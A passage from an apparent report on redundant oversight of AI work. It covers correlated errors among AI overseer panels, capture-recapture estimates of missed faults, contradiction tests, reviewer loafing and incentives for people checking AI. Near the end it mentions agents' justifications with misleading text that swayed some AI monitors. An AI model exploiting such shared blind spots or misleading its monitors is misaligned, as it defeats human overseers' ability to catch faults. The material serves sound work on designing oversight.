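| **Payment code** | 85% | 80% | 70% | 65% |
| **Refund code** | 70% | 70% | 80% | 80% |

Overseers A and B come from one model family, and C and D come from another. The errors of two overseers have a correlation of 0.6 if they share a family and 0.2 otherwise. The table below compares the six possible assignments with w set to 0.5. The last column applies the joint-miss formula for two overseers to each of the two changes and averages the results, assuming that a flag from either overseer stops a change.

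| Payment code | Refund code | Suitability | After penalty | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | C and D | 3.25 | 2.65 | 12.6% |
| A and C | B and D | 3.05 | 2.85 | 8.7% |
| A and D | B and C | 3.00 | 2.80 | 9.2% |
| B and C | A and D | 3.00 | 2.80 | 9.7% |
| B and D | A and C | 2.95 | 2.75 | 10.2% |
| C and D | A and B | 2.75 | 2.15 | 22.6% |

Without the penalty, the program would assign A and B to the payment code, since they are the best at checking it. With the penalty, it separates them, and the overseers miss about a third fewer faults, even though C is weaker than B on payments and B is weaker than C on refunds. Any penalty weight above 0.25 gives the same assignment.

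With two overseers per item, an organisation doesn't really need to choose a weight, because it can calculate each pair's miss rate and minimise that. With three or more, pairwise correlations don't determine what the whole panel misses, as Chen's example showed, so the penalty is only a rough guide. The organisation should test the chosen panel as a whole on items with known faults.

### Skill or diversity?

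The joint-miss formula also shows how much skill is worth giving up for a less similar overseer. In the earlier example, two overseers who each missed 20% of faults, with an error correlation of 0.4, together missed 10.4%. The table shows how high a less correlated second overseer's miss rate could be without the pair missing more than 10.4%.

| Error correlation with the first overseer | Highest miss rate that does as well |
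|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 26% |
| 0.2 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 42% |
| 0 | 52% |

An overseer with independent errors would be useful even if it missed half of all faults, but few AI models come close to that independence. Among Kohli's judges, the average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers. If the current partner misses 20% of faults, that small difference would justify switching to another developer's model only if the new model missed less than about 23%. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) found that mixing model families brought no measurable gain once the monitors were equally skilled.

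Model family is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how overseers perform together. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, choose judges by what each one adds to the panel so far. Using items with known right answers, they repeatedly add the judge that most improves the panel's predictions on items set aside for testing. They stop when no remaining judge would improve those predictions by more than a set amount. They then repeat the selection separately for particular kinds of item, because a judge that adds little overall may be valuable on, say, attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An item's type has to be known before a judge sees the item, or the system can't send it to the right judge.

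On LLMBar, a test in which judges decide which of two answers follows instructions better, the method used about 3.5 judges per item and was right 73% of the time, compared with 68% for the best single judge and 67% for a panel of all seven. But on a large set of people's preferences between chatbot answers, the method kept only one judge, which did slightly better than all seven together.

Calling every judge and learning how much weight to give each one had even lower error than the selective method in nine of ten comparisons, and practically the same error in the other. But it used five to seven judges per item, while the selective method used between one and 3.5. Choosing judges carefully therefore mainly saves money, which could pay for checks on other items.

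Learning the weights requires labelled items, whose correct answers are known, and more detailed ways of combining verdicts require more of them. Seven judges who each answer yes or no can produce 128 patterns of verdicts. An organisation could estimate how often each pattern means a fault, but with a few hundred labelled items it would see many patterns only once or not at all. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) found that simpler methods, such as a weighted average, had lower error than a full table of patterns in 16 of 20 comparisons. With enough labels, the full table did better on artificial data in which the answer depended on a particular combination of six verdicts.

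### Dividing items between people and AI

A person and an AI model are likely to differ more than two AI models do, but people's time is expensive. One solution is to let an AI overseer decide the items it is confident about and send the rest to people.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI rater with access to a search engine judged whether each sentence was accurate, repeating this up to 50 times per sentence. Its most common verdict became its answer, and the share of attempts that gave that verdict was its confidence. Several people recruited online also rated each sentence, and the researchers used their majority verdict.

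| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with the lowest AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 87.7% correct | 60.5% correct |
| People | 80.6% correct | 71.3% correct |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 | 89.3% correct | 71.3% correct |

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but they improved the result because they did better on the sentences that were hard for the AI. For this to work, the AI's confidence had to be a good guide to its errors, and people's accuracy had to fall less than the AI's as that confidence fell. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose one of the best confidence cut-offs using the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

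Showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations raised combined accuracy to 91.3%. Also showing them its verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. The benefit faded as the raters gained experience, and eventually even the evidence alone stopped helping.

This arrangement has almost no overlap, since either the AI or the people decide each sentence. Its weakness is therefore that no person checks the AI's confident mistakes. The AI rater made about 236 errors, but only about 111 were among the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125 or so were among the sentences it was confident about. People could have caught some of these, but only by checking more than 1,600 sentences, about 92% of which the AI had judged correctly.

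For oversight of AI agents, a person should therefore review the items the AI overseer is unsure about, all high-risk items however sure it is, and a small random sample of the rest.

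## Can overlap reveal what every overseer missed?

Checking the same work twice shows where overseers disagree. With one further assumption, it also gives an estimate of how many faults nobody found. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) describes how biologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. If half of the second group have marks, the first catch probably contained about half of the population.

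In software inspection, each reviewer's list of faults takes the place of a catch. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults in a program and another finds 15, and 10 faults are on both lists. The first reviewer found two-thirds of the second one's faults. If that reviewer also found two-thirds of all the faults, there are 30:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Between them, the reviewers found 25 different faults, so about five remain. A manager could use that number to decide whether the program needs another review.

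### Shared blind spots make the estimate too low

The calculation works only if each reviewer is as likely to find a fault the other found as one the other missed. If the program also contains 20 subtle faults that neither reviewer can recognise, they still find 20 and 15 faults, with 10 in common, and the estimate is still 30. But the program now has 50 faults, and 25 of them remain undetected.

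Partly correlated errors have a similar effect. Suppose a program has 100 faults and two reviewers each miss 20%. If their errors are independent, both find 64 of the faults, and together they find 96. The formula then correctly estimates a total of 100, with four missed. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both find about 70, and together they find about 90. The formula now estimates a total of about 91, so the estimated number of missed faults falls from four to about one, while the actual number rises from four to about ten.

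In experiments with planted faults, the true total is known, so we can measure how far off the estimate is. The table applies the formula to two of these. In Song's experiment, Claude and GPT-5.4 reviewed the same programs and texts. In Dong's (2026) *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, a fixed program and an AI model checked tables of scientific data.

| | First found | Second found | Both found | Estimated total | True total | Estimated left | Actually left |
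|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI models (Song) | 56 | 64 | 35 | 102 | 150 | 17 | 65 |
| Fixed program and AI model (Dong) | 92 | 61 | 43 | 131 | 140 | 21 | 30 |

The estimate was much better for the pair that worked in different ways, though luck may have helped. Reviewers who specialise in different faults find few of the same ones, which raises the estimate and can offset the effect of shared blind spots. For the same reason, the formula is useless for overseers who have divided the requirements between them, because they might find none of the same faults, however many each of them finds.

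False alarms also raise the estimate, because they lengthen one list without adding to the overlap. If five of the first reviewer's 20 findings were false, the estimate should have been 15 × 15 / 10, or 22.5, instead of 30. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*. They compared a text search of a very large computer-checked proof with a complete index. About 82% of the search's matches were genuine, and the estimate was 1.22 times what it should have been. Someone therefore has to confirm the findings before using the formula.

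With human reviewers, the method usually underestimates the number of faults. Briand and colleagues tried six versions on eight inspections by NASA professionals of requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known faults. With fewer than four reviewers, no version was accurate enough to be useful. The version they recommend allows some faults to be harder to find than others, but its estimates were typically 27% too low with three reviewers. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report underestimates and propose a correction based on experience. That can help, but it requires past inspections for which the true number of faults eventually became known.

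### Counting actions that no log recorded

The quality of the estimate depends more on how the sources fail than on how many there are. Theodoro (2026) tested this in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*. The test system replayed AI agents' sessions, with 316 to 353 actions per run, and kept one log from the software that sent the actions and another from the software that received them. During each run, Theodoro shut down the programs that forwarded the logs and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later, so both logs lost records at the same time.

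Using only these two logs, the estimate was 54 actions too low on average, and its 95% range contained the true number in just 10 of 277 runs. Theodoro then added a third source, a record of the data as it stood at the end of the run, which the outage could not affect. The range now contained the true number in 269 runs. (Another 23 runs had technical problems, mostly with timing. Counting all of those as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%.)

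A separate simulation shows how easily the method can fail unnoticed. The final record can miss an action that a later one undoes. When the logs were a fifth more likely to lose the actions that the final record also missed, the range contained the true number only 19% of the time but was hardly wider than before.

Better statistics can't remove this weakness. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) points out that two models can fit the observed lists equally well and give arbitrarily different totals, because they make different assumptions about the cases on no list. It advises against producing any estimate unless someone can justify such an assumption. Independence is hard to justify for AI overseers with similar training, so the estimate is best treated as a warning. If even this optimistic method suggests that many faults remain, the work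 needs more review.

### Agreement is not proof

Overseers that give verdicts instead of listing faults can all agree and still be wrong. Kohli's nine judges were right only 90.9% of the time when they were unanimous. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a more extreme case from a search for security flaws, in which more than 80 AI agents endorsed a flaw that did not exist, and a single real test refuted it.

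Two recent methods try to detect the shared mistakes that agreement hides, one by testing the panel on claims with known answers and the other by looking for contradictions.

### JuryProbe

In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) studied panels of three small AI models that judged short factual claims from memory. They made the false claims by changing a number or a name in true ones. Each set had 300 true and 300 false claims. They used half of each set to test the panel and the other half to evaluate their method.

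The method labels a panel high-risk if it meets three conditions on the false claims:

- The average correlation between two judges' misses is above 0.15.
- All three judges accept the same false claim more than 1.5 times as often as independent judges would.
- A statistical test puts the probability of so many unanimous mistakes arising by chance below 5%.

If the panel is high-risk, the same judges recheck every claim a majority accepted, this time using a trusted reference. Claims the majority rejected stay rejected.

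The correlation between the judges' misses was 0.40 for changed numbers and 0.37 for changed names. Among the false claims that GPT-4o could detect, all three judges accepted 15.9% of those with changed numbers, about three times the rate expected if their misses were independent. For changed names, all three accepted 3.1%, which was 18 times the independent rate. A high multiple can therefore accompany a low risk, so a manager also needs the actual rate of joint misses.

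This table shows the results for changed numbers, averaged over ten random splits of the data, with 300 claims to judge in each:

| When the judges get a reference | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Claims needing a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| When they disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 140 |
| When a majority accepts (JuryProbe) | 0% | 58.1% | 151 |
| Always | 0% | 100% | 300 |

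Checking disagreements took nearly as many references as checking accepted claims, but it left a fifth of the false claims in place because all three judges had accepted them. JuryProbe removed those but did not recover the 42% of true claims that the majority had wrongly rejected. That trade-off makes sense only if accepting a false claim is much worse than rejecting a true one.

The zero is a best case because each reference directly contradicted the altered claim. On scientific claims with references from a weak search program, the panel's false acceptances fell from 21.1% to 1.6%, but its acceptance of true claims also fell, from 59.5% to 29.5%. Without references, a panel of three larger models did no better. They unanimously accepted 21 of 190 false scientific claims, compared with 10 for the small models.

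JuryProbe tests whether a panel is high-risk and, if so, rechecks every acceptance. In a control set where the false claims contradicted themselves, the test never triggered these rechecks. This avoided about 85 reference checks per 300 claims and raised false acceptances only from 0.9% to 1.3%. But when Zhou and Lin replaced those false claims with ones in which numbers had been changed, and did not retest the panel, it accepted 42.9% of the new false claims. They did not find a natural set of claims on which the test reliably showed a panel to be safe. An organisation using this method would need to retest its panel on fresh claims with known answers whenever its work changes.

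### Catching overseers in a contradiction

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that some shared errors exist without knowing the right answers. They ask each overseer separately about two opposite statements, exactly one of which is true. For the online shop, these could be "this change writes card numbers to the log" and "this change does not write card numbers to the log". An overseer who accepts both must be wrong about one. If two overseers each accept both statements, they have made the same mistake, whichever statement is false.

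Suppose two overseers judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in ten. In six of those ten, both also accept the true statement, and in the other four, both reject it. The six contradictions prove a shared error rate of at least 6%. The answers to the other four pairs are consistent, so they look exactly like correct ones.

The researchers tested 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They first corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. On three sets of questions, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair of models agreed on was false, and contradictions proved that at least 2% to 11% was false. Contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the questions.

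Checking for contradictions cannot reveal errors that every overseer makes consistently. If the correct answers to a pair of opposite questions were swapped, a shared correct answer would become a shared error, but the verdicts would stay the same. No analysis of the verdicts alone can tell the two apart, so a low contradiction rate is weak evidence of accuracy. Training a model to answer opposite questions consistently could even remove the contradictions without fixing the errors.

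Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on the models' internal signals, using examples with known answers, to rank claims that two models had both accepted. Between 31% and 48% of the claims in its top tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims picked at random. The detector could help people choose which agreements to recheck, but it was much less accurate on kinds of question it had not seen in training. A simpler classifier, trained only to separate true claims from false ones, did better even on familiar kinds of question.

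An overseer that checks different evidence can catch some errors that appear consistently across records. Dong created 25 reports, each with a wrong result that also appeared in the results file and the log. A fixed program that compared all three found nothing wrong, but an AI auditor flagged 23 of the reports, usually because it worked out the result from the code and got a different answer.

### Reading the same work forty times

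Another way to look for shared blind spots is to keep adding reviews and see whether the number of faults found levels off. Dong did this with 110 short faulty programs that had passed a set of visible tests but failed a hidden set. In each review, the auditor read the specification, the visible tests and the program. A program counted as caught if any review flagged it.

| Readings | Faulty programs flagged | Sound programs flagged |
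|---|---|---|
| 8 by the main auditor | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| 20 by three auditors | 48.2% | 36.0% |

A single reading by the main auditor caught 10.7% of the faults. The eighth reading still added about two percentage points, so eight readings did not reveal a limit. Even if the total had stopped rising, that would only have shown that more readings by the same auditor were finding nothing new. Another auditor, which gave nearly the same verdicts every time, quickly stopped finding anything new while missing most of the faults.

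After forty readings by six auditors, 32 of the 110 faulty programs had never been flagged, and only the hidden tests revealed that they were failing. Two AI raters judged that in 25 of these, the specification did not determine what the program should do in the case the hidden test checked. If they are right, the auditors missed many of these failures because they lacked a requirement that someone would have had to write down, not because they had blind spots.

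### Where known faults can come from

To learn what a panel misses, an organisation needs information that does not depend on the panel. It can plant faults, collect items with known answers, wait for later outcomes, or check a random sample much more thoroughly.

According to Briand and colleagues, Harlan Mills proposed in 1972 that planting faults could show how many real ones reviewers miss. If reviewers find 16 of 20 planted faults and 40 real ones, and both kinds are equally easy to find, there are about 50 real faults, so the reviewers missed about 10. Later researchers objected that planted faults are much easier to find, which makes the method overestimate the share of real faults found. It is better to put back real faults from earlier work, as was done for the documents in Briand and colleagues' study.

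Planting many faults in one item can have the opposite effect. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), one Qwen model found 91% of security flaws in files with a single flaw, but 39% in files with nine. *MultiVulnBench*, by Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues, reports a similar decline on 20,000 files. If real changes rarely contain more than one fault, a test should plant one per change.

Items with known answers should include sound ones, to measure false alarms, but someone has to check that these really are sound. In Dong's study of scientific reports, the auditor flagged 12 of 74 supposedly clean reports, and eight of those flags identified real mistakes the researcher had made when building the reports.

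Later outcomes are realistic because they involve faults that actually got through. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) used 40 code changes that had introduced security flaws later discovered by outside researchers, hired testers or the organisation's engineers. Such a collection is slow to build and over-represents the kinds of flaw those people tend to find.

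Of the four, only a random sample represents current work, including faults that nobody thought to plant. The deeper check has to use different evidence or methods, or it may miss the same faults.

### How many known faults are enough?

Suppose a panel's joint-miss rate is about 5%. The number of known-faulty items needed to measure a rate q to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is roughly:

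1.96² × q(1 − q) / d²

For a rate of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, this gives 456 items. A margin of 1 point requires about 1,825. The table shows what a manager could conclude from smaller and larger tests in which the panel missed exactly 5%.

| Known-faulty items | Missed by every overseer | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.9% to 24% |
| 100 | 5 | 2.2% to 11% |
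| 200 | 10 | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| 400 | 20 | 3.3% to 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.8% to 6.5% |

Around 400 items is a reasonable target. With only 100, the manager couldn't tell a panel that misses one fault in ten from one that misses one in forty. The items need to differ from one another, because twenty versions of one tax error mostly test the same blind spot. An organisation that wants separate rates for tax errors and security flaws needs about 400 of each.

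Ruling out a high joint-miss rate takes fewer known faults. If a panel misses none of 59, its rate is probably below 5%. But a panel with a true rate of 1% would fail this test nearly half the time by missing at least one fault.

The panel's miss rate on known faults can then be used to estimate how many real faults it missed. Suppose the panel missed 20 of 400 known faults, or 5%. If the shop makes 10,000 changes and staff confirm 190 of the faults that the panel flags, then about ten real faults got through (190 × 0.05/0.95), with a plausible range of 6 to 16. This estimate is reliable only if the known faults are as hard to find as the real ones.

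### How small can the random sample be?

A random sample can't replace the known faults, because most of its items are sound. If 2% of changes are faulty, a sample would need about 20,000 changes to include 400 faulty ones. The sample can be much smaller if it is used only to measure disagreement and catch a serious error in the estimate.

About 300 changes are enough for that. Suppose two overseers check each one and disagree on 18, or 6%. The plausible range for their overall disagreement rate is 3.8% to 9.3%, narrow enough to reveal a large shift from one month to the next. If a deeper check of the same 300 finds no faults that both overseers missed, such faults probably affect fewer than 1% of all changes. These figures barely depend on the total number of changes, so 300 would be enough for 10,000 (3%) or 100,000 (0.3%).

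The deeper check also tests whether the known faults are too easy to catch. In the shop, the estimate of ten missed faults in 10,000 changes implies an average of 0.3 in a sample of 300. If that estimate were right, the chance of finding three or more would be less than one in 200. A manager who found that many should conclude that the known faults had probably been too easy, and add the new ones to the collection.

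## Do people check less carefully when someone else is checking too?

The calculations so far assume that an overseer misses the same share of faults regardless of who else checks the item. That is reasonable for an AI model that has no information about the other overseers. But people usually know when someone else is checking the same work, and they may check less carefully as a result. Psychologists use the term social loafing for putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone.

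### Two people watching the same machine

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, tested this with 36 people, nearly all of them students. At a simulated control desk for a chemical plant, participants did three jobs at once, including checking an automatic system's decisions against the raw data. Some were solely responsible for this check. The researchers told the others that a partner at the next desk was checking the same decisions and that only the pair's joint result would count. Partners could not see each other's screens.

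| | Decisions fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| One member of a pair | 85 |
| Either or both members of a pair | 125 |

Working with a partner reduced each person's checks by a quarter. If partners had checked as much as people working alone, and had skipped decisions independently, each pair would have covered about 137 decisions. Reduced effort therefore eliminated about half of the coverage a second person could have added. Pairs still covered 13 more decisions than people working alone. This difference was not statistically significant, but with so few pairs the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage. The difference also shrank during the 48-minute session, because people working alone checked slightly more as time went on and partners checked slightly less.

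The automatic system never failed in that experiment, so the experiment measured effort but not missed failures. Cymek measured both in two further experiments, reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). When people worked in pairs and expected only a joint evaluation, each partner found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. Partners who expected feedback on their own performance found about as many failures as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person.

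### Checking after someone else

In an experiment that Cymek and Manzey published in 2022, two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person hardly ever made a mistake, the second checked less often over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone.

*Lean back or lean in?* (2023), which describes that result, reports an experiment with a robot in place of the first person. Forty-two students spent about 90 minutes looking for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. One group worked alone. The other believed the robot had already inspected the boards and marked the defects, though the researchers had prepared the marks. The marks were all correct for the first 240 pictures but left out five defects in the last 80.

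People working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, compared with 4.2 for people working alone, so they missed about twice as many. Yet both groups spent the same time on each picture, looked at the same share of it, and said they had tried hard. Those who followed the robot may have looked at the defects without noticing them. If so, a manager who only tracked how long reviewers spent on each item would miss the problem.

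The evidence is modest. The difference in defects found would fall just short of significance on a conventional two-sided test. People working alone also got more practice, since they had to find every defect in the first 240 pictures themselves. *Idle Minds*, which reports other experiments on teams of people and AI, found that AI's effect on people's effort varied. In comments published by the robotics website Robohub, Cymek said only studies of skilled workers in real workplaces could show how large the problem is.

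The robot and the person together still did much better than one person. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects and people found an average of 3.3 of the other five, so together they found about 98%, compared with about 80% for people working alone. A second checker who slackens can still be useful when the first checker is very good, but will catch fewer of the defects that the first one missed, which are the only ones the second checker is there to catch.

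### A model of effort

A simple model shows why a checker might slacken. Suppose a checker cares only about whether somebody catches the fault. If the other checker catches a share y of faults, then catching a share x is useful only for the 1 − y that the other one misses. Let v be the value of catching a fault, and let the cost of effort be c·x²/2, so that each further improvement is harder than the last. The checker chooses x to maximise

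v·x·(1 − y) − c·x²/2

The best choice is x = (v/c)(1 − y). A checker working alone has y = 0 and catches a share v/c, which we can call a. So:

catch rate = a × (1 − y)

The better one checker is, the less effort the other makes. If two identical checkers would each catch a share a of faults alone, and each responds to the other in this way, both settle at catching a/(1 + a). For example, checkers who would each catch 80% of faults alone each catch only 44% when paired. Even if their errors are independent, together they catch 69%, which is less than one of them would catch alone.

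A second checker leaves total detection unchanged when the pair catches the same share of faults, a, as one checker working alone. This gives the equation (1 − a)(1 + a)² = 1, whose only positive solution is about 0.62. In this model, a second checker raises total detection if each would catch less than 62% of faults alone, and lowers it if each would catch more.

Participants in the experiments slackened much less than this, probably because they also cared about doing their own job well. A more general calculation needs no assumption about motives. It asks how far each checker's catch rate can fall before the pair is no better than one person working alone:

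| Catch rate working alone | Break-even rate for each partner, independent errors | Break-even rate, error correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 36% |
| 80% | 55% | 67% |
| 95% | 78% | 89% |

If two people would each catch 80% of faults alone, the benefit of having both check disappears when each person's catch rate falls by almost a third, provided their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, a fall of only a sixth is enough. Good checkers have the least room to slacken because a second one adds little. A fall of 25%, as in the 2018 experiments, would cancel the whole benefit if each person caught 89% of faults alone and their errors were independent, or if each caught 59% alone and their errors had a correlation of 0.4.

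The model also suggests a remedy. If part of a checker's reward depends on their own catches, whatever the other checker does, slackening becomes less attractive. For two checkers who would each catch 80% alone:

| Share of the reward that depends on one's own catches | Each catches | Pair catches, independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 69% |
| Half | 57% | 82% |
| All | 80% | 96% |

### The cost of watching an AI that is rarely wrong

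A person who reviews an AI's work is like a second checker whose partner is very reliable. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School studied what it costs to keep such a person attentive. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as the AI improves. A company might then reasonably let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The company can also reduce the problem by using an AI whose weak points are predictable, so that people know when to pay attention.

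Suppose that reading one of the shop's program changes carefully costs a reviewer effort worth $1 and catches 80% of faults, while skimming it catches none. The company pays a reward for every change that turns out to be correct. Careful reading affects the reward only when the AI was wrong, which happens with probability p, so it is worthwhile for the reviewer only if

reward × p × 0.8 > $1

If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the reward must exceed $12.50. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the reward must exceed $125, and at an error rate of 0.1% it must exceed $1,250. The company pays this reward on nearly every change, because nearly every change is correct.

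*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct items, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p. More complicated rules, such as a bonus for a perfect record, may slow the growth, but the required pay still rises without limit as p approaches zero. Checking a random sample of the finished work doesn't help, because AI errors are just as rare in the sample. Paying reviewers for agreeing with one another doesn't help either.

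Their solution is for the company to plant faults in a small, random share of the AI's outputs and pay a bonus when the reviewer corrects one. If 5% of the shop's changes contain planted faults, a bonus of $25 is enough to make careful reading worthwhile. The company pays it on about 4% of changes, an average of $1 per change, however rarely the AI makes mistakes of its own. This works only if reviewers can't tell planted faults from real ones, and staff have to make sure no planted faults are released.

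A bonus for each real fault found would also avoid paying reviewers for changes that were already correct. The theorem doesn't rule out such a bonus, because it covers only payments that depend on whether the finished work is correct. But if the AI were wrong once in 1,000 changes, even a careful reviewer would earn the bonus only about once in 1,250 changes, which might not motivate many people.

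Even a well-motivated reviewer gets tired. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer of coding agents' actions who makes no mistakes on the first 25. After that, each review lowers the reviewer's reliability by 2 percentage points, until it reaches 20%. A program scored 125 actions for risk, and the simulation varied how many went to the reviewer. Sending all 125 let 57% of the dangerous actions through, while sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through. When the reviewer made no mistakes on the first 50 actions, sending 72% worked best.

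This pattern follows from Turan's assumption about how people tire, and nobody has yet fitted such a fatigue curve to real reviewers of AI agents. If people do tire this way, an extra review takes time and can also make the other reviews worse, which is another reason to concentrate second checks on the items with the highest expected loss.

### When more guards make a site less secure

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding overseers can do harm as well as waste effort. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure.

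In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan explains Sagan's first reason, which is that any new guard might be working for the attackers. If each guard has a 0.1% chance of being an insider, a force of 10 has about a 1% chance of including at least one, and a force of 100 has nearly a 10% chance. Sagan's second reason is social loafing, meaning that people may make less effort when others share the task. His third is overcompensation, the idea that people who feel well protected may take more risks.

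Cymek and colleagues describe an example from Sagan in which each additional person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. Teams of two or three still do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse. The table shows a similar pattern for a team of guards. Each guard stops 90% of intrusions when working alone, and that rate falls by 15 percentage points for each guard added.

| Number of guards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
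|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each guard stops | 90% | 75% | 60% | 45% | 30% |
| At least one guard stops | 90% | 93.8% | 93.6% | 90.8% | 83.2% |

According to Ghaffarzadegan, Yellman replied that Sagan had overemphasised the dangers of redundancy, and Apostolakis doubted whether guards count as redundant, since one guard may not be able to do the whole job. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Bunn focused on what makes each guard more or less effective. Ghaffarzadegan then simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. In the simulation, insiders could make security fall as the guard force grew, and loafing wasted guards and made the insider problem worse. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself. The simulation used no data from real sites, so it shows only that Sagan's argument is internally consistent.

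The 2018 experiments suggest that accountability can restore the benefit of a second person, at least where loafing is the problem. Insider threats need a different solution, because the danger depends on what one guard can do alone. If opening a store of nuclear material takes two people, one insider can't do it alone. Similarly, an AI overseer that can read and flag the shop's program changes, but can't approve or edit them, adds little insider risk, though letting it open the customer database as well would give attackers another way in.

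### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The observers recorded whether the second nurse checked independently or was "primed", meaning the first nurse had shared information that could influence the check.

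| Doses for which the hospital required a double-check | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double-check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double-check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses nearly always did the required double-check, but almost never independently. Errors were not clearly less common with these double-checks than without them. The odds of an error were 11% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 21% higher. The double-checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

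When double-checking was optional, nurses double-checked 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses may concentrate harder on a check they have chosen to make. But the checks were not assigned at random, so the nurses who asked for one may have been more careful anyway. If nurses instead chose to check the doses most likely to go wrong, checking would reduce the odds of an error by more than 29%.

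The study provides little evidence about independent checks, because there were only 36 of them where the hospital required a double-check. Other research has the same gap. A 2019 review by Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found too little evidence to conclude that double-checks reduce errors or harm, and noted that most comparisons did not establish whether the checks were independent. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient safety organisation, agreed that good studies were lacking, but argued in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should still use independent checks judiciously.

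Loafing is only one reason double-checks fall short. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses also skipped checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms or the lack of a second nurse. Junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. Reminders, training and barcode systems that recorded the checks seemed to help, but only four of the studies tested any remedy. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring double-checks mainly in higher-risk situations, and giving nurses enough time and staff to do them independently.

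### Which remedies work?

Individual feedback has the best experimental support. The 2018 result supports it, and so does *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), which found that partners reduced their effort less when they expected feedback on their own performance. Both studies took place in laboratories, so we don't know whether the effect would last for months. To give individual feedback, an organisation also has to know which faults each person missed. It can find out by planting faults, which also lets it measure the panel's miss rate. Yin and colleagues argue for using planted faults to sustain effort, but their case is mainly theoretical.

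Hiding the first verdict stops the second checker from copying it, but probably won't restore effort by itself. The partners in the 2016 experiment couldn't see each other's verdicts, yet knowing that someone else was checking was enough to make them slacken. An organisation could also hide which items have a second reviewer. If only a tenth of items had one, a reviewer would have good reason to treat each item as if nobody else would read it.

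Named ownership makes one person answerable for each requirement. People who worked alone in the laboratory were in this position, and they checked the most. But a sole checker has no backup. Where a second check is worthwhile, each reviewer can record a verdict under their own name, and the organisation can score them separately. In the model, this is the case where a reviewer's whole reward depends on what they catch themselves.

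AI reviewers don't get bored or resent unfair workloads, but text accompanying the work can sway them. The model that METR used to read agents' transcripts often adopted the agent's point of view. In Zanolini's payment experiments, misleading text in the agent's justification swayed some models but not others. An earlier reviewer's verdict could well sway the same models, though this evidence concerns justifications, not verdicts. An organisation can test its own reviewers by giving them faulty items twice, once with a note saying that another reviewer has passed the item and once without. If they miss more faults with the note, the earlier verdict is swaying them. Hiding the verdict from an AI reviewer takes no effort, so there is rarely a reason to show it before the reviewer has reached its own.

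### The two-person rule in European law

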